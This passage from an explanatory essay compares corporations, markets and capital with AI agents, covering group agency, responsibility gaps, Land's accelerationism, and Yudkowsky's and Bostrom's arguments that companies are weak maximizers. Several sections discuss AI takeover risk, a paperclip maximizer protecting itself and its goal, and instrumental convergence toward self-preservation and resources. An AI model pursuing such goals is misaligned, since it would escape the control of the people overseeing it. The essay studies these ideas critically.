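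So an organization can do something that nobody in it favours, even without a greedy chief executive or a badly designed bonus. This is a more exact version of the essayists' claim about corporations. However, we can't infer from the dilemma which way the organization will depart from its members' wishes. The bank's procedure produced a loan that its directors thought unwise, but the manufacturer's made the company more cautious than its directors. To explain a steady drive towards profit this way, one would have to show why the procedures or the premises keep favouring profit. Pettit also stresses that the members remain ultimately in charge. If the three bank directors notice what their policy has done, they can change it.

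### Is it only a manner of speaking?

List argues that if we can't make sense of how certain organizations behave without treating them as agents, we have a provisional reason to think these agents are real. His argument relies on the premise that we generally accept things as real when our best explanations need them, as physicists do with electromagnetic fields. It is his reply to the many people who will still feel that a sentence such as "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" is shorthand for what its managers, directors or shareholders intend.

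In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) finds this unconvincing. She thinks talk of group agents is convenient, and compares it to thermodynamics, which describes a gas in a few simple laws although statistical mechanics can explain those laws by the behaviour of particles. With enough patience or help from AI, someone might explain what a group does by describing its members one by one. When majority voting gives contradictory results, as in the discursive dilemma, she would instead say that the attempt to form a group view has failed. If the members accept some outcome anyway, she sees an agreement among individuals and no need to add a group mind.

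Pettit's reply to this kind of objection depends on the dilemma. If a board's view were always the view of most directors, "the board believes the product needs recalling" could be shorthand. But to stay consistent, a board sometimes has to adopt a view that most directors reject, so its members have to construct a position for the board as they go along. In a passage of their 2011 book *Group Agency* that Spiegel quotes, List and Pettit add that we miss patterns in what groups do if we look only at individuals.

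This answers the simplest form of the objection but not Spiegel's, because anyone who knows the three directors' votes and the company's procedure can still work out that the company will order a recall. List and Pettit accept this. They hold that what a group thinks and does depends entirely on what its members contribute, though in a complicated way. The remaining dispute is over whether a description that we could replace in principle, but hardly ever in practice, picks out something that exists. The answer matters little to whether a bank is an optimizer, because the bank's lending will recover from a flood or a resignation just as reliably if "the bank" is a convenient name for several hundred people and their rules.

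Another worry is how such a group could begin. In *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Townsend (2013) points out that, on Pettit's account, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group, which only an existing group agent seems able to do. Pettit's later emphasis on individual consent suggests an answer. A company's founders can each agree to voting rules before the company exists, and the company can start making decisions once they follow those rules.

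### Who answers for what a group does

List uses what lawyers and philosophers have learned about corporations as a guide to AI, whereas the essayists used AI to warn people about corporations. He thinks a group agent can even count as a special case of an AI system, one that runs on people and their procedures instead of electronics. He argues that both can create a *responsibility gap*, where an organization or machine causes harm that we would blame a person for causing, but no person is fully to blame.

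His example, taken from Pettit, is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts did not hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List thinks that people are responsible for a group's actions only if they knowingly carried them out, authorized them or designed the organization, and that their shares of the blame may not add up to the whole. He would close this gap by holding the company itself responsible. A similar gap could arise if a medical AI caused harm even though its developers, owners and users had all been careful.

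List thinks a responsible agent must be able to make moral judgments and respond to them, have the information it needs and control its choices. Leftover blame isn't enough to make something responsible, because then we could blame a hurricane. He proposes that regulators license powerful organizations in high-stakes settings only if they have structures that ensure they meet these conditions, and enough money or insurance to pay for the harm they do. Compliance departments and ethics committees are examples of such structures, though they achieve little if nobody listens to them. For AI systems in such settings, he would require either the same abilities or a legal representative who takes over full responsibility. Where a responsible AI isn't realistic, he suggests making its owners or operators liable even if they did nothing wrong.

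Spiegel objects that a penalty on a company always falls on individuals, and often on the wrong ones. American regulators fined Facebook about $5 billion for privacy violations, and she points out that an employee who knew nothing about the violations may lose their job because of such a fine. She would rather pursue the people who made the decisions. List and Pettit also want to hold those people responsible, but they think that penalizing the group as well gives its other members a reason to challenge whoever speaks for it. This is plausible for directors and large shareholders, but much less so for a collections clerk.

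*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, raises a different difficulty. A diagnostic system could spare many patients from misdiagnosis long before anyone knows how to build a moral one, so requiring AI to be moral may lead to avoidable deaths. List's fallback of strict liability would let hospitals use the system, but it places the whole burden on people who, by assumption, aren't fully to blame. A no-fault insurance scheme could compensate patients without that burden. But it might weaken the incentive to build safer systems, and preserving that incentive is one of List's reasons for favouring strict liability.

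The reply also questions the comparison between corporations and AI systems. A corporation consists of its members, some of whom have agreed to answer for it, whereas the programmers of an AI system aren't parts of it and may lose contact with it once it is on the market. List acknowledges this difference and adds that AI systems can run with little or no human input, which no corporation has been able to do.

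### Agents that have had enough

Like Kuipers's definition of an agent, List's three conditions don't specify how much of anything an agent wants, so the parish that stops once its church roof is on can satisfy them. Pettit says that a group agent will have a goal or, more likely, a set of goals. For corporations, he lists the services and goods they provide and "ultimately the generation of suitable profits". A firm can reach suitable profits, so his account fits a firm that satisfices at least as well as one with an unbounded objective.

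Solving the discursive dilemma doesn't turn a group into a maximizer either. The board has to make its judgments consistent with one another, but the directors of a bank can do that while wanting exactly £600 million in loans. List also allows the members of a group agent to keep disagreeing about its objectives, sometimes bitterly, as long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does.

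List does make one remark that seems to support the stronger claim. He says that a profit-maximizing firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested, rational maximizer better than any human does. This is probably true of a firm that maximizes profit, but it leaves open how many firms do. He cites the economic theory of the firm as evidence that social scientists need to treat firms as agents, and that evidence would hold even if the theory were wrong about maximizing, because Simon's satisficing firms also have goals and act on them.

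Being an agent may help a firm to limit itself. Pettit argues that a group with an authorized voice can make commitments. When a board announces what the company intends, it can't later excuse itself by saying that it misread the company's intentions, because the announcement gave the company that intention. The board can also pledge that the company won't change its mind, if a reputation for keeping its word is valuable enough. A bank could therefore promise a regulator to cap its lending, but it would have this reason to keep the promise only as long as its reputation was worth more than the extra loans.

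A market can't make such a promise, because it has no decision procedure. The banks and borrowers in a town, for example, have not authorized anyone to decide how much the town should borrow, and no rule turns their opinions into a common view. Prices carry information about scarcity, which is a little like the market having beliefs, but each lender acts on that information for its own purposes. The market also fails Pettit's test. An economist might predict quite accurately how lending would change if a flood closed the high street, but would do so by working out how each bank and borrower would respond, much as we would have to guess what the strangers on the beach would do about a child on a cliff.

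If the banks formed a cartel, with a committee that set each bank's quota and adjusted it when conditions changed, the cartel could well be a group agent. Without any such arrangement, total lending might still rise as if somebody were aiming for that, perhaps because of economic selection, but group agency wouldn't explain it. List's remedies would also have nothing to apply to, since a regulator can license or fine each bank in the town but not the competition between them.

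## The accelerationist case that capital itself is the agent

Accelerationists think the capital moving through a market is an agent, even though the market itself fails Pettit's test for one. In their view, banks, boards and governments are capital's instruments. They took much of this idea from Karl Marx, who tried to explain why investing money for profit has no natural stopping point.

### Money that has no reason to stop

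In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx compares two ways of using money. A peasant sells corn for £3 and buys clothes with the money. Marx writes this as C-M-C, because a commodity becomes money and the money becomes another commodity. The peasant wanted clothes, so the process ends when he has them. A merchant buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 in order to sell it again, which is M-C-M. This would be absurd if he expected only his £100 back, since he could have kept the money and avoided the risk. He sells the cotton for £110, so Marx writes the circuit as M-C-M′, where M′ is the original sum plus an increment that Marx calls surplus-value.

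The peasant's needs limit how much he trades, but the merchant has no such limit because he starts and ends with money. £110 differs from £100 only in amount, so any reason he had for turning £100 into £110 is an equally good reason for turning £110 into £121. If he puts everything back into cotton and earns 10 per cent a year, he has £259 after ten years and £1,083 after twenty-five, with almost £100 of that earned in the final year.

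A second merchant also earns 10 per cent, but spends the £10 on his household every year. After twenty-five years he still has £100, although he has completed M-C-M′ as often as the first. The circuit permits endless growth but doesn't force anyone to reinvest. Marx's argument applies only if someone aims to expand value, in which case no sum will ever be enough.

Marx deals with the second merchant partly by definition. He says that a man functions as a capitalist only in so far as getting more and more wealth is the sole motive of his operations. In that role he is "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". A merchant buying dinner for his family is not acting as a capitalist. "Capitalist" therefore names a role, as "underwriter" does, but one in which the work never counts as done. People can leave the role without ending the circuit. When the first merchant retires,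 he may hand his £1,083 to a fund manager whose job is to make it grow.

In places Marx goes further and calls value itself the "active factor", which changes from money into goods and back and expands on its own. But he also says that M-C-M′ is how capital appears at first sight to someone who looks only at buying and selling. The fuller circuit in his *Capital Volume II* includes production between the two. The capitalist buys labour and materials, the workers turn them into goods worth more than those inputs, and the capitalist sells the goods. Marx still calls the self-expansion of value "the determining purpose" of the circuit, but value can't expand without the workers' labour.

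### Land's runaway circuit

The British philosopher Nick Land gives people a much smaller part. His *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) starts from two kinds of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating down when a room is too warm and up when it is too cold, so the temperature stays near the setting. In positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and a hum grows into a howl.

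Land thinks capitalism is a positive feedback circuit in which commercialization and industrialization stimulate each other. Suppose a mill owner earns enough to buy faster looms. Cloth becomes cheaper, more people buy it, and the sales pay for even faster looms. Land calls the resulting escape from old limits *deterritorialization*, a term from the French theorists Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. He thinks the circuit has no purpose beyond its own growth and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

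He had already dismissed greed as an explanation in "Machinic Desire", a 1993 essay collected in *Fanged Noumena*. He asks what could be more impersonal than a rich capitalist striving to double $10 billion, and calls such a person a servo-mechanism for expanding capital. This resembles Marx's account of the capitalist as personified capital, but it leaves very little of the person.

The essay also contains Land's best-known claim, that what looks to humanity like the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". D'Ancona reports in *Nick Land the dark magus of AI* that Land has long believed that capitalism *is* AI. The Dangerous Maybe, in *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, explains this as the thesis that capitalism is the process by which artificial superintelligence comes into existence. Stross compared companies to AI to warn people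 about both, whereas Land sees capitalism and AI as early and late stages of the same thing.

Land's later essay *Teleoplexy* describes the mechanism more soberly. He defines acceleration as the way capital accumulation is structured in time, and he borrows from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk the idea that people grow richer by a roundabout route, consuming less now and putting the difference into better tools. Better tools make more money, which pays for better tools, so Land thinks that once this is under way, economic and technological growth are barely distinct. His word *teleoplexy* means roughly the intensity of this process, including its complexity, efficiency and intelligence. *Green Accelerationism*, by Diffractions Collective, quotes him saying that teleoplexy guides what markets select, through measures such as productivity and the value of capital assets. The collective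 finds it confusing that teleoplexy both is and isn't a purpose, since it overturns every fixed purpose it meets, yet Land insists it has a direction.

According to Non.copyriot's *Nick Land`s Teleoplexia and Capital*, Land lists corporations among the things that might obstruct the process, along with states, intelligence agencies and large cities, because they can distort the price signals it depends on. The individual company, which the essayists see as a misaligned AI, may therefore be an obstacle to Land's agent, capital itself.

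### Whether to speed it up

Marx sometimes wanted capitalism to advance faster so that it would end sooner. In an 1848 speech that Land quotes, he said he favoured free trade because it was destructive and would hasten the social revolution by pushing the conflict between workers and owners to an extreme. In 1972, Deleuze and Guattari similarly suggested that the revolutionary path might be to "accelerate the process" of the market.

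Land keeps the idea of accelerating capitalism but drops the revolution that this was supposed to bring about. He sees no difference between destroying capitalism and intensifying it, because capitalism already destroys its own earlier forms more thoroughly than any revolutionary could. In "Machinic Desire" he calls for ever more uninhibited markets, even though he expects the process to displace humanity. Marx wanted to abolish capitalism partly because it makes people serve the growth of wealth when wealth ought to serve them. Land accepts this description but sides with capital. Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, calls this attitude a kind of ecstasy that leaves Land too little critical distance from the growth he describes. In 1988 Land was still encouraging a feminist revolt against capital, but he has since moved to the authoritarian far right.

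Left accelerationists want the technology without the capitalism, and they disagree with Land about whether the two can be separated. *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, written by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams in 2013, is the best-known statement of their position. It begins with climate breakdown and argues that inherited political forms are badly inadequate to such dangers. Some left accelerationists put their hopes in the computer because it can run any program and so, as Non.copyriot presents the argument, might serve ends other than profit.

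Land replies that the separation is wholly artificial. He writes that anything able to feed acceleration consistently "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". But this makes his claim true by definition. Soviet planners roughly quadrupled steel output between 1928 and 1940, with terrible human suffering, and they did it without private owners or a stock exchange. Either industry can accelerate for years without capital, or "capital" no longer means M-C-M′ and is just another word for rapid industrial growth, in which case we learn nothing from being told that capital is behind the growth.

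### A drive without a purpose

The statistician Cosma Shalizi describes something nearly as vast and strange as Land's machine, but denies that it wants anything. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he argues that the singularity has already happened and that we call it the industrial revolution, which is close to Runciman's dating. He says it left behind huge systems for processing information, namely the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracies, with an "implacable drive" to draw more and more of the world into themselves. He calls "drive" the best word he can find, because "agenda" and "purpose" would make these systems sound too human. He thinks they calculate constantly but aren't intelligent in the way people are.

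His collaborator, the political scientist Henry Farrell, explains this kind of calculation with the example of car batteries in *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023). A battery maker doesn't need to know how anyone mines lithium, only what it costs, because the price summarizes scattered knowledge that no one person could hold. Bureaucracies do something similar with categories and rules. Both systems show tendencies that one can't trace to particular people's wishes, but Farrell denies that they make choices of their own. He compares them to a Ouija board, where several people rest their fingers on a pointer and it seems to spell out messages from a spirit.

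In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi list Land's self-aware, all-devouring capitalism among the myths that confuse people about technology. They say that markets, bureaucracies and existing AI all lack anything one could reasonably call intentionality. The claim about AI is harder to accept now that people give AI systems goals and leave them to work out the steps, as Shen and colleagues did with their business teams. But the claim about markets could still be true even if some AI systems have intentions.

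Shalizi claims that bureaucracies and markets share a drive to expand, but Marx's circuit, M-C-M′, can't explain why a tax office grows, because a tax office doesn't buy in order to sell. If Shalizi is right, either the cause is something more general than capital or two different causes have similar effects. He doesn't say which, and without a mechanism, "drive" mostly names the growth rather than explaining it.

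### Growing and aiming

Positive feedback doesn't require a goal. Suppose a woman puts £100 in a savings account at 3 per cent and forgets about it. The interest earns interest, and after a hundred years, long after her death, the account holds £1,922. This is pure positive feedback, in which money makes more money without any goods being bought or sold in between. But if the bank cuts the rate to zero, the account stops growing, and nothing in the feedback moves the money to a bank that pays better. The woman might have moved it herself, because she wanted the money to grow and could look for another way to achieve that.

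Goals don't require positive feedback either. A thermostat's feedback is purely negative, yet it compares the temperature with a target. Negative feedback is much closer to aiming than runaway positive feedback, such as a microphone's howl, which involves no comparison with a target. Land nevertheless treats negative feedback as opposed to everything that interests him. The bank that lends to small businesses has both kinds. Its profits pay for more lending, and its managers correct any shortfall against the annual target. When Land writes that the positive circuit is all there is to capital, he leaves out the part of the bank that looks most like an agent.

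One way to tell an agent from a self-amplifying process is to block it and see what happens. An agent can accept a loss now for a gain later, and can try a method it has never used because it expects the method to work. Rerouting alone isn't enough to show agency, since floodwater also finds its way around a wall, though it won't climb a ridge to reach a lower valley on the far side.

Markets do quite well on part of this test. If a lithium mine floods, the price of lithium rises, some battery makers use less of it, others buy from another country, and prospectors start looking for new deposits. Nobody has to direct the whole response. Lenders also adapt to obstacles. Suppose a government caps interest on small-business loans at 8 per cent when a bank has been charging 12. The interest on a one-year loan of £10,000 falls from £1,200 to £800, so the bank's managers add an arrangement fee of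 £400. If the government bans the fee, they may lend to landlords instead. From a distance, capital itself seems to be looking for ways around these obstacles.

However, every step in these examples involves somebody looking after their own income. The prospector wants to find lithium, and the bank's managers want to meet their target. "Capital" is more than a name for all of them together only if treating it as an agent helps us predict something that their separate aims don't. For instance, if capital were an agent that sought its own growth, we would expect it to sometimes sacrifice an owner's profit to protect the total, as an ant colony loses workers to save the nest.

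The run on Northern Rock is some evidence against the idea that capital itself is the agent. Each depositor who queued to withdraw money was acting sensibly, since anyone who waited might lose their savings, but together they were destroying the bank. Other lenders had already protected themselves by refusing to lend to it. The run ended when the British government guaranteed the deposits, and a few months later it took the bank into public ownership. So a state defended the wider system, although Land regards the state as one of the main obstacles to capital. One case can't settle the matter, and perhaps states are part of the agent after all. But then accelerationists have to say in advance which state actions would count as capital's and which as resistance to it.

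Accelerationists can easily reply that crises are part of the process, and Land does say that capitalism's destruction of itself is simply what capitalism is. But if growth and collapse are both evidence that capital is doing what it wants, no observation could show that it wants anything.

### What accelerationists can answer

Land's most interesting answer is that the demand for a further purpose is a mistake. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer relies on the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes a passage in which Land rejects this thesis. He accepts instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with different final goals tend to pursue the same means, such as self-preservation and resources, but argues that these means are the only real purposes. Nature, he writes, has never produced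 a final value except by exaggerating a useful means. Parents love their children, for example, because parents who did so left more descendants. On this view, growth for its own sake is a real purpose and needs no further one.

The origin of values doesn't settle what anyone values now, though Land may well be right about that origin. People can love an adopted child while knowing that the child doesn't carry their genes. Pollack adds that if nature supplies no higher purpose, he is free to choose his own, and he chooses human ones. Land's argument also explains only how a creature that already seeks resources as a means could come to seek them as an end. It doesn't show that capital seeks anything, and capital's growth doesn't show this either, since the savings account grows without seeking anything.

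Steady growth also doesn't show what the growth is for. For forty years, a merchant who reinvests every penny so that he can later found a hospital looks exactly like one who wants only more money.

Another answer is that the agent doesn't fully exist yet. *The Future Takes Care of Itself* (Tyler, 2026) describes Land's "Capital-AI" as still incomplete but already shaping the present by selecting the paths through which it will emerge. The claim that it is incomplete amounts to a forecast that capitalism will produce an artificial agent, which could come true even if capital has never been one. Investors' expectations can explain the claim that it already shapes the present, without any backward causation. People who pay £25 for a share because they think its dividends will grow are acting on a future they have imagined. In 1999 investors put fortunes into internet companies whose profits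 never arrived, so those profits can't have caused the investment.

The most defensible answer relies on selection. Tyler attributes to Land the idea of *teleonomy*, in which a system behaves as if it had goals, much as total lending did in the example of the two banks with fixed habits. Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* describes competitive traps of this kind without supposing a real mind behind them. But this is only the weaker claim about markets, and Land set out to show that capital is an agent. Tyler objects that Land turns a historical tendency into an agent in its own right, and so leaves labour, law and colonial violence out of the history of capitalism.

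The philosopher Reza Negarestani objects in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) that Land treats selection as the final judge of what deserves to survive. Which firms survive depends on their environment, and people build much of it. They decide, for instance, whether a failed bank's owners lose everything and how much of their own money the owners must put behind each loan. A bank that doubles its lending every three years may beat a cautious rival under one set of rules and fail to get a licence under another.

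## The case that corporations are too human and too disorganized to be maximizers

The sceptics in this section think people matter a great deal to how a company behaves, while accelerationists see them as little more than parts that capital uses. In the sceptics' view, a company is limited by how fast its people think, by their disagreements and by their fears. They expect a superintelligent AI to be far more dangerous than any company, and they dislike comparing the two partly because it makes such an AI seem familiar.

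Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this case in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the explainer site Arbital. He compares companies with people one ability at a time, because companies are smarter at some things and not at others.

### Airliners and Go

Yudkowsky agrees with Stross that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But he imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010, before computers could beat the best human players. Its managers could let the strongest player on staff choose the moves, but thousands of colleagues would add little, so the company would lose to the world champion.

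Corporations can divide some kinds of work more easily than others. One team at Boeing can design a wing and another the landing gear, as long as they agree on how the two fit together, and engineers can test each part separately. But a Go player can't hand the left side of the board to a colleague, because a stone there may decide a fight on the right fifty moves later. In a passage Pollock quotes in his notes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says more generally that loosely connected groups may fail at problems whose parts depend on one another in complicated ways, so that nobody can check one step on its own. He suggests that strategy may be such a problem. Yudkowsky thinks so too, and says that companies often seem worse at strategy than their own chief executives.

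The best-known test of this is a 1999 chess game. Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, played over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on every move. The team had about a day and a half per move and advice from four young experts, a group of Russian grandmasters and several chess programs. Kasparov won after four months and said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

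The World owed much of its strength to Irina Krush, a 15-year-old American champion who gathered everyone's suggestions and refutations into a single analysis. Her recommendation won every vote from the 10th move to the 50th. Her advice on the 54th move was a mistake that gave Kasparov a forced win. On the 58th, her recommendation arrived late because of an email mix-up, and voters chose the weaker of two moves.

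Later crowds have done slightly better. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 opponents in 2024, but a crowd twice that size drew with Magnus Carlsen a year later. Carlsen told TarjeiJS that the crowd had played "very, very sound chess" (*Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). The crowd also had expert mentors, according to *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (The Week in Chess, 2025). So a well-advised crowd can play about as well as the best person alive, and far better than its average member, but none of these crowds won. The games are only rough evidence about companies, which don't usually set strategy by public vote.

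Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, uses a simple model to explain why adding people helps so little. In the model, a company asks many people for a strategy and keeps the best one. The quality of their ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of the ideas fall between 90 and 110. The best of ten ideas will then average about 115, the best of a hundred 125 and the best of a thousand 132, so going from a hundred people to a thousand adds only about seven points.

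Employing more people improves a company's strategy only so much, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and the company's leaders still have to recognize the best one. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a commentator thought was a mistake, but the move contributed greatly to AlphaGo's win. If a junior employee at a company of human Go players had proposed that move, the company would probably have rejected it.

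### More people, the same speed

Hiring more people doesn't make any of them think faster. If an underwriter takes two hours to review a loan file, ten underwriters can finish 40 files in an eight-hour day instead of four, but each file still takes two hours. Engineers call the number of files finished in a day *throughput* and the time that one file takes *latency*. Hiring raises the bank's throughput, but it may make latency worse, because a bank with ten underwriters may also send files to a committee for review.

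*Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a group reading Bostrom's book, gives the example of a shoplifter stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee may try to stop the thief, but no faster than anyone else would. If the company handles the theft more cleverly than one person could, it is because its managers planned the staffing and procedures months or years before.

Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why companies are controllable, since even governments can sometimes react in time. Governments can also react too late, and Stross thought the European rule on cookies came fifteen years late.

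Bostrom distinguishes three forms that superintelligence could take:

- A *speed superintelligence* can do what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields.
- A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that is beyond people in practice, as much human thinking is beyond other animals.

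AISafety.info explains that companies come closest to collective superintelligence because they can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. They still fall short of it, since Bostrom reserves the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than today's groups. Companies are even further from speed and quality superintelligence. No number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

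One reader of that article thought it underrated organization, because adding people only produces more of the same, while arranging them cleverly enough might create a deeper mind than any one person's. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but progress has been slow. In another passage that Pollock quotes, Bostrom estimates that all efforts to improve networks and organizations raise humanity's total capacity by perhaps 2 per cent a year at most, a rate at which it would take 35 years to double.

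### Failing the tests of a maximizer

A slow company with a mediocre strategy could still pursue profit without limit. Yudkowsky has other reasons to doubt that companies maximize anything. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent *instrumentally efficient*, relative to you, if you can never think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chooses. A modern chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to amateurs, so if it makes a move that looks foolish to them, they should assume that the move is better than it looks.

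Companies are often inefficient. A company's share price commonly rises as soon as the board fires a bad chief executive or corrects some other mistake. Many investors may have recognized the mistake for years, but it continued because they couldn't make money by correcting it themselves. If companies were efficient, a customer could get the best nuclear power plant anyone can imagine simply by writing a good enough contract.

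This test mostly measures competence, though. A foolish investor can overlook better strategies and still want as much money as he can get. Yudkowsky's points about motive are stronger objections to the claim that companies are maximizers.

The people in a company want different things. Bostrom thinks it nearly impossible to make everyone in a large group share exactly the same purpose, at least until someone can make people docile with drugs or genetic selection. Executives also consider their own safety. Suppose a scheme to hide fees would earn a bank £50 million, with a one-in-ten chance that the director who approves it goes to prison. The bank might profit on average even after paying a fine, but the director would gain perhaps a £200,000 bonus and may well refuse. Yudkowsky gives the example of a company that has a rival's chief executive assassinated. Even if the plan worked, the people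 who took the greatest legal risks would not receive all the benefits.

Divided interests don't always make a company less harmful. The New England loan officers earned bonuses for lending more, while their employer bore the losses when borrowers defaulted. The bank did a poor job of maximizing its profit, but that didn't help the borrowers who couldn't repay.

Yudkowsky also points out that nobody will go to any length to keep a company alive or protect its goal, as a paperclip maximizer would to protect itself and its goal. Executives sometimes fight for their company's survival, but sometimes they are lazy even as competitors gain on them. Yudkowsky grants that some companies, such as tobacco firms, have often behaved psychopathically towards outsiders. But even a tobacco firm's staff might object if its plans required killing them. He thinks companies rarely act in a unified way against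 the personal interests of all their directors, employees and shareholders.

This limit does protect the people inside the company, but a tobacco firm can sell cigarettes to millions of outsiders without coming near it. Outsiders have to rely more on the rivals, governments and public that every company faces, who, as Yudkowsky also points out, think as fast as the company's own staff. They would be less evenly matched against a much faster AI that could copy itself.

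### What follows for AI

Yudkowsky rejects two opposite conclusions that people have drawn from comparing corporations to AI. The first is that AI will be safe because humanity has survived centuries of corporations. He thinks this experience teaches very little about AI, just as keeping cats teaches very little about living with a tiger. The second is that corporations are the real danger, so people should stop worrying about AI. He considers this a change of subject unless its proponents have already shown that superintelligent AI is harmless or very unlikely. Scott Alexander makes the same objection to Chiang on Slate Star Codex.

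Katja Grace gives a more careful version of the argument from survival in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). She replaces "AI" with "corporation" in a standard argument that AI will probably destroy humanity. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to make those goals match human values exactly, and corporations can do far more than individuals. The same reasoning implies that corporations will probably take control of the future, but hardly anyone expects that. Grace allows that corporations may be safer because they consist of humans, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. If so, she says, the argument about AI needs to include these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

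Yudkowsky's comparison supplies many of the differences that Grace asks for. But it also makes the case for AI risk depend on future AI having the speed, unity and depth that companies lack, and nobody can find out whether it will have them by studying companies.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, objects that she should consider governments instead of corporations, because the American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any corporation. Humanity's survival alongside powerful organizations is less reassuring once governments are included, since governments have fought two world wars and built thousands of nuclear weapons.

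### What the objections leave standing

Most of the work companies do for money can be divided among many people, so it is more like designing an airliner than playing Go. A bank can lend more just by hiring, without anybody having a brilliant idea. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveyed seven experiments on small groups and found that the results mostly favoured the group. In one, from 1938, groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. That fits the sceptics' distinction between divisible and indivisible work quite well, because people can share out the clues of a finished crossword, whereas each word in a new one restricts the others. The groups were much smaller than a company, so the experiments are weak evidence about how far the advantage grows with group size.

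A company also doesn't need to maximize perfectly to do harm. A commenter on Arbital objected that efficiency is sufficient for many of the effects people worry about but necessary for almost none of them, and that the danger doesn't suddenly appear when a system becomes smarter than people in every way. The reply was that efficiency helps distinguish superintelligences from much weaker things, such as corporations, that people are tempted to treat as equally worrying. Both can be right, because a company may be much less dangerous than a superintelligence and still push up lending or cigarette sales year after year.

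Bostrom himself imagines an organization that can run almost any business and invent almost any technology, but gets a few of the most important questions wrong and collapses after a short burst of growth. Northern Rock, which grew fast on risky funding, was a real example on a smaller scale.

If companies are weak, flawed optimizers, they may also be useful for practicing AI alignment. The commenter on Arbital thought that many ways of aligning AI would also work on organizations, and that people reason better about AI when they picture an idealized corporation than an idealized human. *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment* proposes that a good method for aligning AI should also let someone run a company whose values don't drift.

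Finally, the sceptics' arguments are about single companies, not markets. Yudkowsky himself thinks that hardly anyone can reliably predict large movements in big companies' share prices over a month. A commenter at AI Impacts suggested that markets do better than companies because they combine the knowledge of many more people. A share price is only an estimate, though, and traders who know that a bank has a bad strategy usually can't change it. But a rival bank can open nearby and take its customers, even if the rival's directors disagree just as often and are just as timid.

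## Whether competition makes firms act as if they maximize

A bank that keeps losing customers to a rival will shrink or close, whatever its directors want. If this happens often enough, the surviving banks could look like profit maximizers even if nobody at them was trying to maximize anything. Kuipers and Land both rely on this idea, but economists have done most of the research on it.

In 1939 two Oxford economists, Robert Hall and Charles Hitch, argued that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs, not by the calculations in economics textbooks. Other economists replied that businessmen did make those calculations, more or less. As Levallois (2008) explains in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, the American economist Armen Alchian thought what businessmen were thinking was irrelevant.

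### Survival without aiming

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving a day later, although no traveller planned anything. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic moves there too, without any traveller changing course.

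His business example works the same way. Suppose wages rise, and every employer in an industry tells a researcher that he hasn't changed the size of his workforce. Firms that happen to use fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than the rest, so they are more likely to survive. After some years the average firm uses fewer workers per machine, as textbook theory predicts, even if every employer told the truth.

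Alchian thought businesspeople can't maximize profit because they can't know what each choice will bring, though he didn't think they really act at random. A bank choosing between safe and risky borrowers faces two ranges of possible profits. If the risky range has a higher average but bigger losses, "maximize profit" doesn't determine which to choose. So businesspeople copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup or a usual amount of advertising. Some copy badly and stumble on something better, which others then copy.

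People can also learn by trial and error, but Alchian thought this worked poorly. He compared the learner to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock without ever finding the top of the mound. If conditions keep changing, a manager also can't tell whether profits rose because of the new policy or the new conditions.

For Alchian, a firm survives if it makes a positive profit, the same low bar that Simon described. The most successful firms need not be maximizing, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners are loafing. The online essay *evolution and freedom* makes the similar but more general point that selecting for some result often produces agents who care about things that merely go along with it. A shopkeeper who adds 40 per cent to cost because the last owner did may stay in business for decades without ever asking which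 price would earn the most.

Even long survival is weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. Someone who saw only those pairs might attribute the leaders' success to skill, although it was due to chance.

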